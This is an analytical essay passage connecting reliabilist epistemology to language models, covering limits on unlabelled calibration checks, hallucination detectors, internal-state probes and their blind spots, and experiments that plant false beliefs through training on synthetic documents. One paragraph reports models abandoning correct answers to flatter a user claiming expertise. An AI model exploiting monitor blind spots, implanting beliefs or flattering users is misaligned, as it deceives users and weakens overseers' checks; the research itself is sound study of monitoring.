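In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen describes two ways to defend reliabilism. One is to accept that bootstrapping can justify beliefs and argue that this is less bad than it seems. The other, which Briesen prefers, is to deny that reliabilism lets bootstrapping justify beliefs. Anyone who applied Roxanne's procedure to a source, good or bad, would conclude that the source was reliable. That conclusion would often be wrong, so the procedure is unreliable, even though it gives the right answer in her case.

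Vogel had considered this reply and asked how the whole process could be unreliable if every step is reliable. Jonathan Weisberg places the fault in the final generalisation. Under his "No-Feedback" rule, roughly, conclusions drawn from a source do not count as fresh data about that source. Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that a complete ban on such reasoning is unwarranted and that more modest restrictions are enough. Titelbaum's diagnosis covers the case in which one reading is enough, but neither of these proposals obviously does, because that case involves no generalisation.

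Vogel also objected that the same piece of reasoning can be classed under many types of process. Roxanne's reasoning seems reliable if we describe it as reading a good gauge, but unreliable if we describe it as using a source to confirm its own reliability. Briesen answers that reliabilists have to choose between such descriptions for every belief, so bootstrapping adds no new problem for them.

Reliabilists who reject bootstrapping can still say that Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full, because this only requires the gauge to be reliable. But Briesen concedes that without circular reasoning they cannot answer a sceptic who doubts whether we are justified in believing that our beliefs about the world are justified. Similarly, a language model might know a great many things without any outside check and still have no way to establish that it is reliable.

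Other philosophers have tried to explain what would establish reliability. Fleisher (2017), in *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, adds a condition to reliabilism that requires people to test each of their methods against their other methods, as Roxanne could test her fuel gauge with a dipstick. The methods that do the testing presumably need testing too. James Van Cleve argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Crispin Wright tries to avoid both bootstrapping and scepticism by holding that we may trust basic sources such as perception without evidence, but he does not count a fuel gauge as a basic source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution.

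### The same problem in numbers

Roxanne simply concludes that the gauge is reliable, whereas most monitors give a degree of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a proposal to use calibration to measure the reliability of processes that produce degrees of confidence.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and reports a confidence of 0.9 each time. In one possible world, 900 of the answers are right, so the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) is 0. In another, 600 are right and the calibration error is 0.3. The questions, answers, confidence scores and activations are the same in both worlds, so this is the same-state argument applied to a whole set of answers.

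An evaluator without labels has to give the same estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 0 would be off by 0.3 if only 600 answers were right, and an estimate of 0.3 would be off by 0.3 if 900 were. The best compromise is 0.15, which is off by 0.15 either way. The distances from any estimate to 0 and to 0.3 add up to at least 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more. Choosing the estimate at random would not help, because the average distances would also add up to at least 0.3. *The Verification Tax* proves this for a gap of any size and notes that the bound does not depend on how many answers the evaluator sees, so a million unlabelled answers would be no better than a thousand.

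Telling the evaluator the overall accuracy would not solve the problem either. Suppose the model gives 500 answers a score of 0.9 and another 500 a score of 0.6, and 750 of the 1,000 answers are right.

| | Right answers among the 500 scored 0.9 | Right answers among the 500 scored 0.6 | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 450 | 300 | 0 | 0.70 |
| World B | 300 | 450 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

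In world A the scores are perfectly calibrated and moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In world B they rank wrong answers above right ones. Someone who knew only the scores and the total of 750 could not tell which world they were in, so labels are needed to measure discrimination as well as calibration.

The model could use its own answers as the labels, but then all 1,000 would be marked right. *The Verification Tax* states that self-labelling gives a calibration error of zero for any deterministic classifier, but this is true only if the stated confidence is always 1. A model that always reported 0.9 would appear underconfident by 0.1, even if 400 of its answers were wrong.

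### How far the theorem reaches

The paper's general theorem is stronger than the example, and part of it is too strong. According to the theorem, any estimate made without labels has a worst-case error of at least 0.5, as long as the gap between confidence and accuracy can vary fairly freely with confidence. The proof compares a perfectly calibrated model with one whose accuracy always differs from its stated confidence by 1. At a confidence of 0.9, this would require an accuracy of 1.9 or −0.1. A gap of 1 is possible only where the stated confidence is 0 or 1, for example if a model claims certainty and is always wrong.

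Restricting accuracy to values between 0 and 1 gives a smaller bound. At a confidence of 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy can be anything from 0 to 0.9, so the best estimate of it without labels is 0.45, which may be off by as much as 0.45. At 0.5, the gap can't exceed 0.5, so the bound falls to 0.25. The theorem's main point still holds, because the error remains large and more unlabelled answers do not reduce it.

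The bound also concerns the worst case, which an evaluator may have reason to think is unlikely. Suppose similar models have never been less than 80% accurate on similar questions. If that holds for this model too, the gap at a stated confidence of 0.9 is at most 0.1, and an estimate of 0.05 is off by at most 0.05. *The Verification Tax* describes self-evaluation as giving "exactly zero information about calibration", but this holds only for an evaluator who assumes nothing about how the model's signals relate to the truth. The evaluator's assumption in this example came from labelled answers collected earlier, and it may be wrong for a new model.

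An evaluator without labels can still rule out some levels of accuracy by finding inconsistencies in a model's output. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from asking 500 questions twice, and the two answers to each question contradict each other. At most 500 can be right, so a model that reports 0.9 for all of them has a calibration error of at least 0.4. The proof wrongly assumes that every level of accuracy is compatible with what the evaluator sees. Kato's audit used a similar inconsistency, probabilities that added up to more than 1. This method gives only a minimum calibration error, which may be zero for a model that never contradicts itself.

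The paper also applies its theorem to judge models, which are language models used to evaluate other models' answers. It concludes that without labels no judge can do better, however capable it is. This is correct if the judge knows nothing relevant beyond the questions and answers it is given. But a judge may have learned from other texts that Obama was born in Honolulu. The proof assumes that the judge would behave identically in both worlds, whereas a judge with such knowledge might mark more answers wrong in the world where more are wrong.

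Suppose the judge answers the same 1,000 questions, gets 950 right and agrees with the model on 900. The judge made only 50 mistakes, so at most 50 of the shared answers are wrong, and the model got at least 850 right. Where the two disagree, the model can be right only if the judge is wrong, which adds at most 50 correct answers to the 900 shared ones. The model's accuracy is therefore between 85% and 95%, which rules out the possibility that only 600 of its answers are right. A second model can serve as an outside check in this way, but the calculation depends on knowing that the judge got 950 right, which requires labelled answers.

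According to another theorem in the paper, even an evaluator with full access to the model's weights and training data needs fresh labelled answers, and access helps only if it narrows down the form the gap can take. Labels from one set of questions also do not guarantee calibration on another set. Jeff Dunn, a philosopher who defends calibration as a measure of reliability, similarly says that a process should be well calibrated across a range of nearby possible situations, not just on the beliefs it actually produced.

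### Confidence can still predict correctness

A model's confidence can still be useful. *The Verification Tax* tested three models on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. In all three, answers given with higher confidence were right more often. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. The researcher needed the answer key to discover that these models were more like world A than world B.

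The paper also reports that confidence usually failed to predict the size of the calibration gap. It gives the share of model and test combinations with no statistically significant correlation as 80% in one place and 89% in another. Either figure is weak evidence, because the correlations compare groups of answers with similar confidence, and several of the published significance levels are what one would get from only three to five groups. The correlations also do not test the theorem, because the theorem concerns what an evaluator can work out without labels, and calculating a calibration gap requires labels.

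### Learning from true statements alone

The main lesson of the work by Karbasi and colleagues is that a detector may need statements labelled false as well as statements labelled true. In their work, a detector that sees only true statements usually cannot learn whether a model ever produces a falsehood.

They analyse this as a game between a detector and an adversary. The adversary picks the actual world and the model. They treat the model as the set of statements it can produce. The detector eventually sees every true statement. At each turn, it can also ask a finite number of questions about which statements the model produces and which are true in each possible world.

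The game resembles language identification, a task E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, in which a learner hears sentences from an unknown language and must eventually settle on the right language from a list. Detection is possible for exactly the same lists as identification. To prove that identification makes detection possible, suppose the detector can identify the actual world. It can then go through all possible statements in order, looking for one that the model produces and that is false in that world, and it will find one if one exists.

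The other half uses a working detector to identify the actual world. The learner discards each candidate world in which any statement it has received is false. True statements cannot rule out oversized worlds, in which everything actually true is true along with some further statements. The learner therefore constructs, for each remaining candidate, a hypothetical model that states everything true in that candidate, and runs the detector on it. The detector eventually flags the models based on oversized worlds as hallucinating. From some point onwards, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the actual world.

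In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which lists allow identification. Each world must have a finite set of truths that do not all hold in any smaller world on the list. A world is smaller than another if its truths are only some of the other's. The earlier example of the club with a possible age limit fails this test, because any finite set of ages found in a club with no limit could also be found in a club with one.

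Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a different list, in which each world is the set of multiples of some number. This example does not work, though the mistake does not affect the theorem. The smallest number in each set is the one whose multiples make up the set. That number must eventually appear, so the detector can identify the world from the smallest number it has seen.

A detector that is given only true statements is partly in Roxanne's position. If a model states too much, true statements will never reveal it. Statements labelled as false can show that the model is wrong, but if it makes no errors, the detector cannot be certain of that at any turn. The theorem also does not establish how many labels are needed.

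Many of the game's simplifications make detection easier. The detector has unlimited computing power and time, every statement is clearly true or false, and nobody gives it mistaken information. Karbasi and colleagues infer that detection is likely to be even harder in practice. But the task is also unusually demanding, because one falsehood among billions of statements counts as hallucination. The researchers leave open whether it would be easier to detect that the share of falsehoods exceeds some threshold, which is closer to what users want to know. The models in the game also produce statements without prompts, and the researchers believe, but do not prove, that their results extend to models that answer questions.

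### What internal signals add to text

All the evaluators discussed so far could in principle look inside the model, but users of a commercial model often see only the text it produces. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* argues that this restriction creates a further limit.

Suppose someone asks a model what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. Suppose we count a model as honest if it does this at least 90% of the time. If the model's behaviour depends only on the question, then to be honest in both cases it would have to report the conclusion at least 90% of the time and also decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible.

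The paper presents this as a result about text, but it would also hold for an overseer who could read every activation, because the same model processing the same question has the same activations whether or not the study exists. The result assumes that the weights are the same in both cases. A model trained on text that included the study might behave differently from one trained in a world without it.

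A second theorem depends more directly on what the supervisor can see. With access to documents, the model could behave differently depending on whether the study exists, but it would still have to learn to do so. Suppose the supervisor who rewards its answers does not have time to check a plausible one. The supervisor sees the same text whether the answer is well founded or invented, and so gives the same reward. Training then cannot teach the model to give that answer in one case and withhold it in the other. Adding more judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. According to the paper, the theorem does not cover training data that people have had time to check properly.

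As a remedy, the paper proposes that providers release some of the numbers a model computes as it writes, especially its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The researchers tested this on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 questions, half answerable and half designed to make models invent something. Entropy detected invented answers with an AUROC of 0.757.

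They then measured how much entropy helped a judge who could verify only some of the answers. Without any verification, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. When the judge used entropy to choose which 30% to verify, the figure rose to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when the judge chose by answer length. Verifying a random 30% and correcting every error found would have given about 83%, so roughly half of the improvement with entropy came from choosing which answers to verify.

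Entropy measures how decisive a model is, not whether it is right. The paper argues that ordinary training cannot produce a model that has low entropy while writing wrong tokens, but its own results include a counterexample, in which the models had lower entropy when inventing citations than when giving real ones. Refusals such as "I don't know" also have low entropy, which makes them look like confident right answers. The paper therefore advises users to set thresholds with held-out data from their own field, which in practice means questions whose answers somebody has checked.

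Labels were just as important for interpreting the models' stated confidence. When the researchers asked models how confident they were, the AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, because the models tended to report the most confidence in answers they had invented. Scores this far below 0.5 are still useful, since reversing the confidence ranking would give an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72. But only someone who has checked a sample of the answers can know that the ranking needs reversing.

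The limits on text and the limits on unlabelled evaluation therefore have different remedies. An overseer who saw the model's internal signals could sort 1,000 equally fluent answers into 500 with low entropy and 500 with high entropy. But the overseer could not tell from the signals alone whether the low-entropy answers were more accurate, as the high-confidence answers are in world A, or less accurate, as in world B. Checking 50 answers from each half would normally show which. About 45 of the low-entropy answers and 30 of the others would be right in a case like world A, and the numbers would be reversed in a case like world B. The overseer could then apply the signal to unchecked answers, if the new questions were similar enough to the checked ones.

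### Why the halting problem is a different matter

Some proofs that language models must hallucinate come from the theory of computation. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Ziwei Xu and colleagues similarly proved in 2024 that no language model can avoid hallucinating if the right answers may follow any computable rule. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* contrasts this kind of limit on computation with its own limit on verification. The 2024 proof implies that every model gets some question wrong, but not that a model must be wrong about Obama's birthplace or unable to detect such a mistake. A system can also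 avoid false statements by declining to answer, as a theorem-proving program does when it reports that it has found no proof. Labels are needed even when the right answer is trivial to compute. A one-line program could print the name of a town's mayor, but somebody has to tell the programmer who won the election. Without outside information, even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not detect that its answer was out of date.

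## Experiments on detecting false answers from internal states

Researchers who test hallucination detectors have a list of right answers, which an internal monitor lacks. They ask a model questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and measure how well a score based on the model's internal states or repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones. A detector can do well on average and still have a serious weakness. For example, it may catch nearly every guess about an obscure person but miss errors the model makes confidently.

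### How well detectors do on average

Semantic entropy, which measures whether repeated answers agree in meaning, was the leading method in 2024. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets, and its average AUROC was 0.790. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a probe trained on labelled answers scored 0.687. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions.

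Semantic entropy is not suited to detecting what Farquhar and colleagues call "consistent errors learned from the training data", though their questions produced some of those too. They argued that arbitrary errors must still be a main kind, because semantic entropy outperformed a probe that can also detect other kinds. This argument depends on how good the probe was, and probes have since improved a great deal.

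*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for invented names and other details in long answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy scored 0.68 and a simple probe scored 0.89. A stronger version, which also involves training small adjustments to the model, scored 0.93 there and 0.89 or 0.90 on four smaller models. Probes also work on questions about pictures. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) combined several probes into one detector, which scored between 0.74 and 0.87 across three models and two question sets. Internal states therefore often contain signs that an answer is false, and researchers can use labelled examples to find them.

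Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for realistic factual questions and found that most AUROCs lay between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. In the researchers' simulation, a quarter of the answers were wrong. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The share of right answers withheld fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

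The 5% target appears to be a share of all questions, not of the answers the model still gives. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves with an AUROC of 0.71, that reading reproduces the 52% figure almost exactly. For every 100 questions, the user would then see 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about one in eight of the answers shown would be false.

The long-form probe's score of 0.93 is close to the level at which a system could withhold suspect answers without losing many correct ones. But the score averages over confident errors and guesses, so it does not show which errors the probe misses.

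### Guesses and false associations

Cheang and colleagues grouped errors by how they arise and measured how well each group could be detected. They gave 12,293 prompts to each of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of … is".

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name. Attention is the mechanism by which a model carries information from one word to later ones. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word shifted. If the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated hallucination. "Chicago" is an example of an associated hallucination, and "Portland", the guess about Brenda Johnston, is an example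 of an unassociated one.

LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's totals were similar. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, and tested them on 200 new examples of each. They also tried several scores that need no probe. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Detector | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
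|---|---|---|
| Probe reading the last word of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe reading the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe reading attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Number of Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every method detected unassociated hallucinations well, but none detected associated ones reliably. The best probe for Mistral scored 0.92 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.63 on associated ones. In a further test with the detection threshold at 0.5, the detector caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations while wrongly flagging about 8% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, the corresponding figures were 60% and 32%.

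Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. That was no higher than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

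Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but they were more common for famous people. For the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so about 29% of the errors were associated hallucinations. For the least viewed people, associated hallucinations made up only 1% of answers. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will see these errors more often than the overall figure suggests.

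The gap between 0.69 and 0.93 partly reflects how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined the two groups by how strongly an answer depends on the person's name, so associated hallucinations were bound to resemble correct answers in this respect and unassociated ones were bound to differ. A probe could therefore score well on unassociated hallucinations by detecting weak dependence on the name, without detecting anything about truth. This fits the researchers' own conclusion that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned.

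The researchers acknowledge that the labels explain the similar flow of attention, but they offer other evidence that the labels do not directly determine. Corrupting the activations at the person's name, or at the last word, affected correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly. They also measured how cleanly the groups separate in one of the model's later layers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations versus correct answers and 0.00 for associated hallucinations versus correct answers.

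The cutoff between the groups is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average for correct answers, many of which must fall below it, so an error just under the cutoff counts as unassociated even though it depends on the name as much as many correct answers do. The overlap between associated hallucinations and correct answers is incomplete. The best probe scored 0.69, well above chance, so the activations contain some trace of the error or of something that tends to accompany it. A probe with more training examples might find more.

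### Errors made with high certainty

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly in six out of six attempts, then placed them in two distracting settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, answers questions from his cleverer friend Alice.

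The researchers measured the models' certainty in three ways, including token probability and semantic entropy, and for each measure chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold. The same questions tended to produce these confident errors in both settings, so random slips do not explain them. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, 36% of the trivia questions that produced a confident error in either setting did so in both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. That version was also more overconfident than the original. It gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9, while the original gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.5.

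These results show that certainty is an unreliable guide even when the model has the right answer stored, but the errors may still be detectable. An internal monitor could repeat the question without mentioning the child or the students and detect a conflict if the answer changed. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded errors that the model makes however the question is worded, which are the most likely to escape such a check.

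Step-by-step reasoning reduces errors but can make the remaining ones harder to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without an instruction to reason first. On the 57-subject exam MMLU, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 81% to 92%, but the AUROC for detecting errors from its token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.76. On a set of science questions, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77. For a small model built for reasoning, it fell from 0.72 to 0.64 on MMLU.

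Cheng and colleagues attribute the decline to rising confidence. After several steps of reasoning, the model assigned a high probability to its final answer whether the answer was right or wrong. Another cause may be that reasoning corrects the easy errors, where the model was already uncertain, and leaves the harder ones. Reasoning still benefits users overall, since Llama's errors on MMLU fell by more than half. In further tests on open questions and summaries, methods that compare repeated answers held up better than methods that read internal states or ask the model to assess its own answers.

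### New kinds of question

A probe may learn any feature that separates right from wrong answers in its training examples. If the wrong answers are usually longer, for instance, it may learn to detect length and fail on questions where length is unrelated to correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) review several studies since 2024 in which probes lost much of their accuracy on new question sets.

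Researchers tried to keep the probe from relying on shortcuts such as an answer's length or style. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was appropriate. Right answers appeared equally often with each word, and so did wrong answers, so neither these features nor the added word alone indicated whether the word was appropriate.

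Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes on trivia questions and tested them on two other question sets without further training. They used three models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters. The results for the smallest, Gemma-2-2b, show both the usual problem and the improvement.

| Test questions | Ordinary probe | Probe with added "True" or "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.77 | 0.76 |
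| HaluEval, a second general set | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA, mostly about obscure subjects | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Across the three models, the new probes scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA. They beat the ordinary probes in five of the six comparisons. The two kinds of probe also used activations from different words, so the labelling scheme may not explain the whole difference.

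The researchers conclude that models contain a signal of correctness that carries over to new questions. The signal is weak for obscure subjects and also seems harder to isolate there. When they compressed Gemma's activations from 2,304 numbers to 64, the probe kept 95% of its advantage over chance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. This gives some support to Yona and colleagues' doubt that one representation of truth covers rare facts.

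Larger models give better results on simple statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. The probes achieved an AUROC above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and also worked well on the other four. But they were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

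Part of this failure came from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Probes trained on simple statements scored 0.74 on such flattering answers in the base model but only 0.62 in the chat version. A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lie together did well on each kind. Ying and colleagues infer that a probe can fail on new material even if the model has a general sign of truth, because the training examples may not have been varied enough to isolate it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that a probe's success on new tasks also depends on which layer it reads, what instructions the model receives and how many steps are needed to check a statement.

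Varied training makes self-monitoring depend on somebody labelling examples of each kind. Ying and colleagues also used easy statements, such as "A triangle has three sides". A model with 70 billion parameters has learned that this is true, so a high score shows that the model represents familiar truths and falsehoods differently, but not what happens when it mistakes a falsehood for a truth.

### Truth or the model's own opinion

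If asked, a model would usually endorse its right answers and reject its wrong ones. A probe trained on labelled answers could therefore score well whether it learned to detect truth or what the model would endorse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that researchers can establish what a probe measures only by testing it on cases where the possible targets differ.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which models misjudged their own answers. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept the questions that had produced at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu focused on right answers that the model firmly rejected and wrong answers that it firmly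 endorsed. A detector of truth should give the rejected right answers higher scores, while a detector of the model's opinion should give the endorsed wrong answers higher scores.

Lu derived a simple probe from correctness labels alone on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. Lu also separated the part of the signal associated with correctness from the part associated with the model's opinion. The opinion part carried over between subjects for every model, while the correctness part scored below chance every time. Differences in answer length or probability did not explain the pattern.

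Because Lu selected questions on which the models wavered and kept only firm verdicts, the results do not show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. They do suggest why confident errors are hard for probes to detect. If a probe has learned to detect what the model would endorse, it will classify "Chicago" as true for the same reason that the model gives that answer. Reading the activations would then add little to asking the model whether the answer is true.

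Tan, Sun and colleagues' labelled probes did better on errors that a model repeats every time, but their training and test questions came from the same set, while Lu's probes had to work on a different subject. A probe may pick up signs of error specific to one kind of question, such as the topics on which a model tends to go wrong. Those signs would be useful to anyone who had labelled answers from the same field, but they would not give the probe a general ability to recognise falsehood.

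### Planted falsehoods and limits in principle

When a model answers an ordinary question wrongly, researchers often can't tell whether it holds only a false belief or has also stored the right answer. They can remove much of this doubt by planting the false belief themselves, as Slocum and colleagues did by training models on artificial documents. Because Slocum and colleagues know which belief is false and how the model acquired it, their experiments come closest to directly testing whether internal states reveal a sincere error.

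Researchers applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to a model with 70 billion parameters. They applied stricter probes, trained with labels for other planted facts, to a model with 8 billion parameters. The results depended on how plausible the falsehood was.

| Planted falsehood | Example | Probe trained on ordinary statements | Probe trained with labels for other planted facts |
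|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly read it as true | Missed every one |
| Event before the end of that training | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly read it as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly read it as true | Detected |
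| Blatant falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often failed to read it as true | Detected |

The probe trained on ordinary statements provides limited evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues also stated the false claims in the model's prompt without training the model on them. The probe still classified most of these claims as true, although the model often abandoned them when challenged. A "true" classification may therefore show only that the model is temporarily going along with a claim.

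Claims planted by training were much harder to correct. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this reduced its belief only slightly. Most of the beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. The researchers then showed the model a text containing its planted falsehood and asked what was wrong with it. Even with this outside information that an error existed, the model usually failed to find it unless the claim was among the least plausible.

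Sutradhar and Roger tested whether this kind of training destroys whatever sign of falsehood a model had. They trained 25 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, then checked their readout of each copy's activations for terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms still appeared in the readout for other false facts, but not for the one the copy had learned.

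Planted beliefs may still differ from beliefs that a model acquires in the usual way. Sutradhar and Roger found that copies trained on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. A probe might detect this damage, or the unusual style of artificial documents, instead of the falsehood. The stricter probes' success with subtle and blatant falsehoods therefore does not prove that they found a representation of truth.

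The probes' failures do not establish a limit in principle either. Slocum and colleagues looked for a single direction in the model's activations, and a more flexible probe might succeed where theirs failed. In the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, flexible probes outscored the best linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10 on trivia questions. The experiments on internal states also cover only models of up to 70 billion parameters, and outside researchers cannot read the activations of the leading commercial models. Planted beliefs do not seem easier to dislodge in larger models, since Slocum and colleagues report that they are at least as deep there.

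Even a perfect probe could not detect from the model's internal state that the planted claim about Indonesia is false. If Indonesia really had withdrawn its application, the researchers could have used exactly the same documents, and the same training would have produced the same model. By the same-state argument, anything a probe found in that model would be a trace of the documents, not of the claim's falsehood. This limit follows from how the model acquired the claim, so the probes' failure is expected but does not prove the limit.

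Experiments can help show how many real errors are like this one, and how many occur even though the model has also stored the right answer or something that conflicts with the wrong one. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check what the training text contained about each question. Cheang and colleagues had only Wikipedia page views, which roughly indicate how often the text mentioned a person but not whether it named the right father.

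## Experiments on whether models can report their own uncertainty

A model that cannot tell when it is wrong might still report how unsure it is. Yona and colleagues call this goal faithful uncertainty and consider it much easier than telling when an answer is wrong.

Under their definition, a model is faithful if its linguistic uncertainty matches its intrinsic uncertainty for each answer. Intrinsic uncertainty is how likely the model is to give conflicting answers if it receives the same question again. Linguistic uncertainty is the doubt it expresses, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "I might be mistaken". When a faithful model says "I am confident", it would probably give the same answer next time. A model that attached the same hedge to every answer would fail this test even if the hedge matched its overall error rate.

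A model that is 60% confident in each of 100 answers cannot pick out the wrong ones, but a faithful model can hedge every answer to match that confidence. If 60 are right, the user gets those 60 and has been warned that the other 40 might be wrong. Hedging does not help when the model is confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only giving models more knowledge will reduce them.

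Even if faithful reporting is possible in principle, it may be hard to achieve. Yona and colleagues say that current models usually sound sure even when they are internally unsure. Training on fixed examples of hedging can backfire because models differ in what they know. A model trained to say "I don't know" about a fact it does know learns to express doubt it does not have. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name, and appear to monitor itself without using its internal state.

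### Whether confidence is luminous

Many philosophers have thought that people can always tell what they believe, even if they cannot always tell what they know. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) defends this view against Williamson. It calls a state bright if anyone in that state is in a position to believe that they are in it. The paper accepts that the margin-for-error argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge, but denies that it extends straightforwardly to belief. Srinivasan had defended Williamson by turning from belief to degrees of confidence. The paper replies that this leaves room for a constitutive connection between confidence and belief, and that a suitable account of how people form beliefs about their own beliefs can then block the argument.

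A language model's stated confidence is not guaranteed to reflect the probabilities behind its answer. The model computes the probabilities behind an answer such as "Chicago" at one step and those behind "I'm sure" at another, and training can change one without the other. Experiments are needed to test whether they match.

Even a well-trained model would probably have some margin for error. Suppose it should say "I'm sure" whenever it has at least an 80% chance of repeating its answer, and it can estimate that chance to within 5 percentage points. At 82% it should say "I'm sure", but it cannot know that the chance has reached 80%, so this condition is not luminous. This does little harm, because the model can still know that the chance is between 77% and 87% and report "about 80%". An honest mistake, by contrast, can occur far above the threshold, even when the model would repeat its answer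 every time.

In *Losing confidence in luminosity*, Goldstein and Waxman (2020) argue that luminosity fails even for a perfectly reliable person, without assuming that knowledge must be safe. They define confidence in a claim as the chance that someone will rely on it when deciding what to do. This can differ from the probability the person assigns to it. In their example, a bag holds 99 red balls and one black one. Billy thinks the next ball is 99% likely to be red, but he still pays $1 for a ticket worth $1,000 if the ball is black. He isn't relying on the ball being red, so his confidence in that claim is close to zero.

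They argue that a perfectly reliable person relies on a claim in exactly those nearby situations where it is true. Suppose coldness runs from 0 to 1, a woman feels cold above 0.70, and knowledge requires a confidence above 0.70. If nearby situations are those within 0.10 of her actual coldness, then at 0.72 they run from 0.62 to 0.82. She feels cold in three fifths of that range, so her confidence that she feels cold is 0.60. She therefore feels cold without knowing it, and she knows it only once her coldness exceeds 0.74.

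Goldstein and Waxman define confidence by what someone would do in other situations, and Yona and colleagues define a model's uncertainty by what it would answer on other occasions. Reporting that uncertainty is therefore harder than reading a stored number. The model's weights and the question determine how often its complete answers would agree with each other, but the model produces one token at a time, so it would have to estimate that frequency from whatever signs are in its current state.

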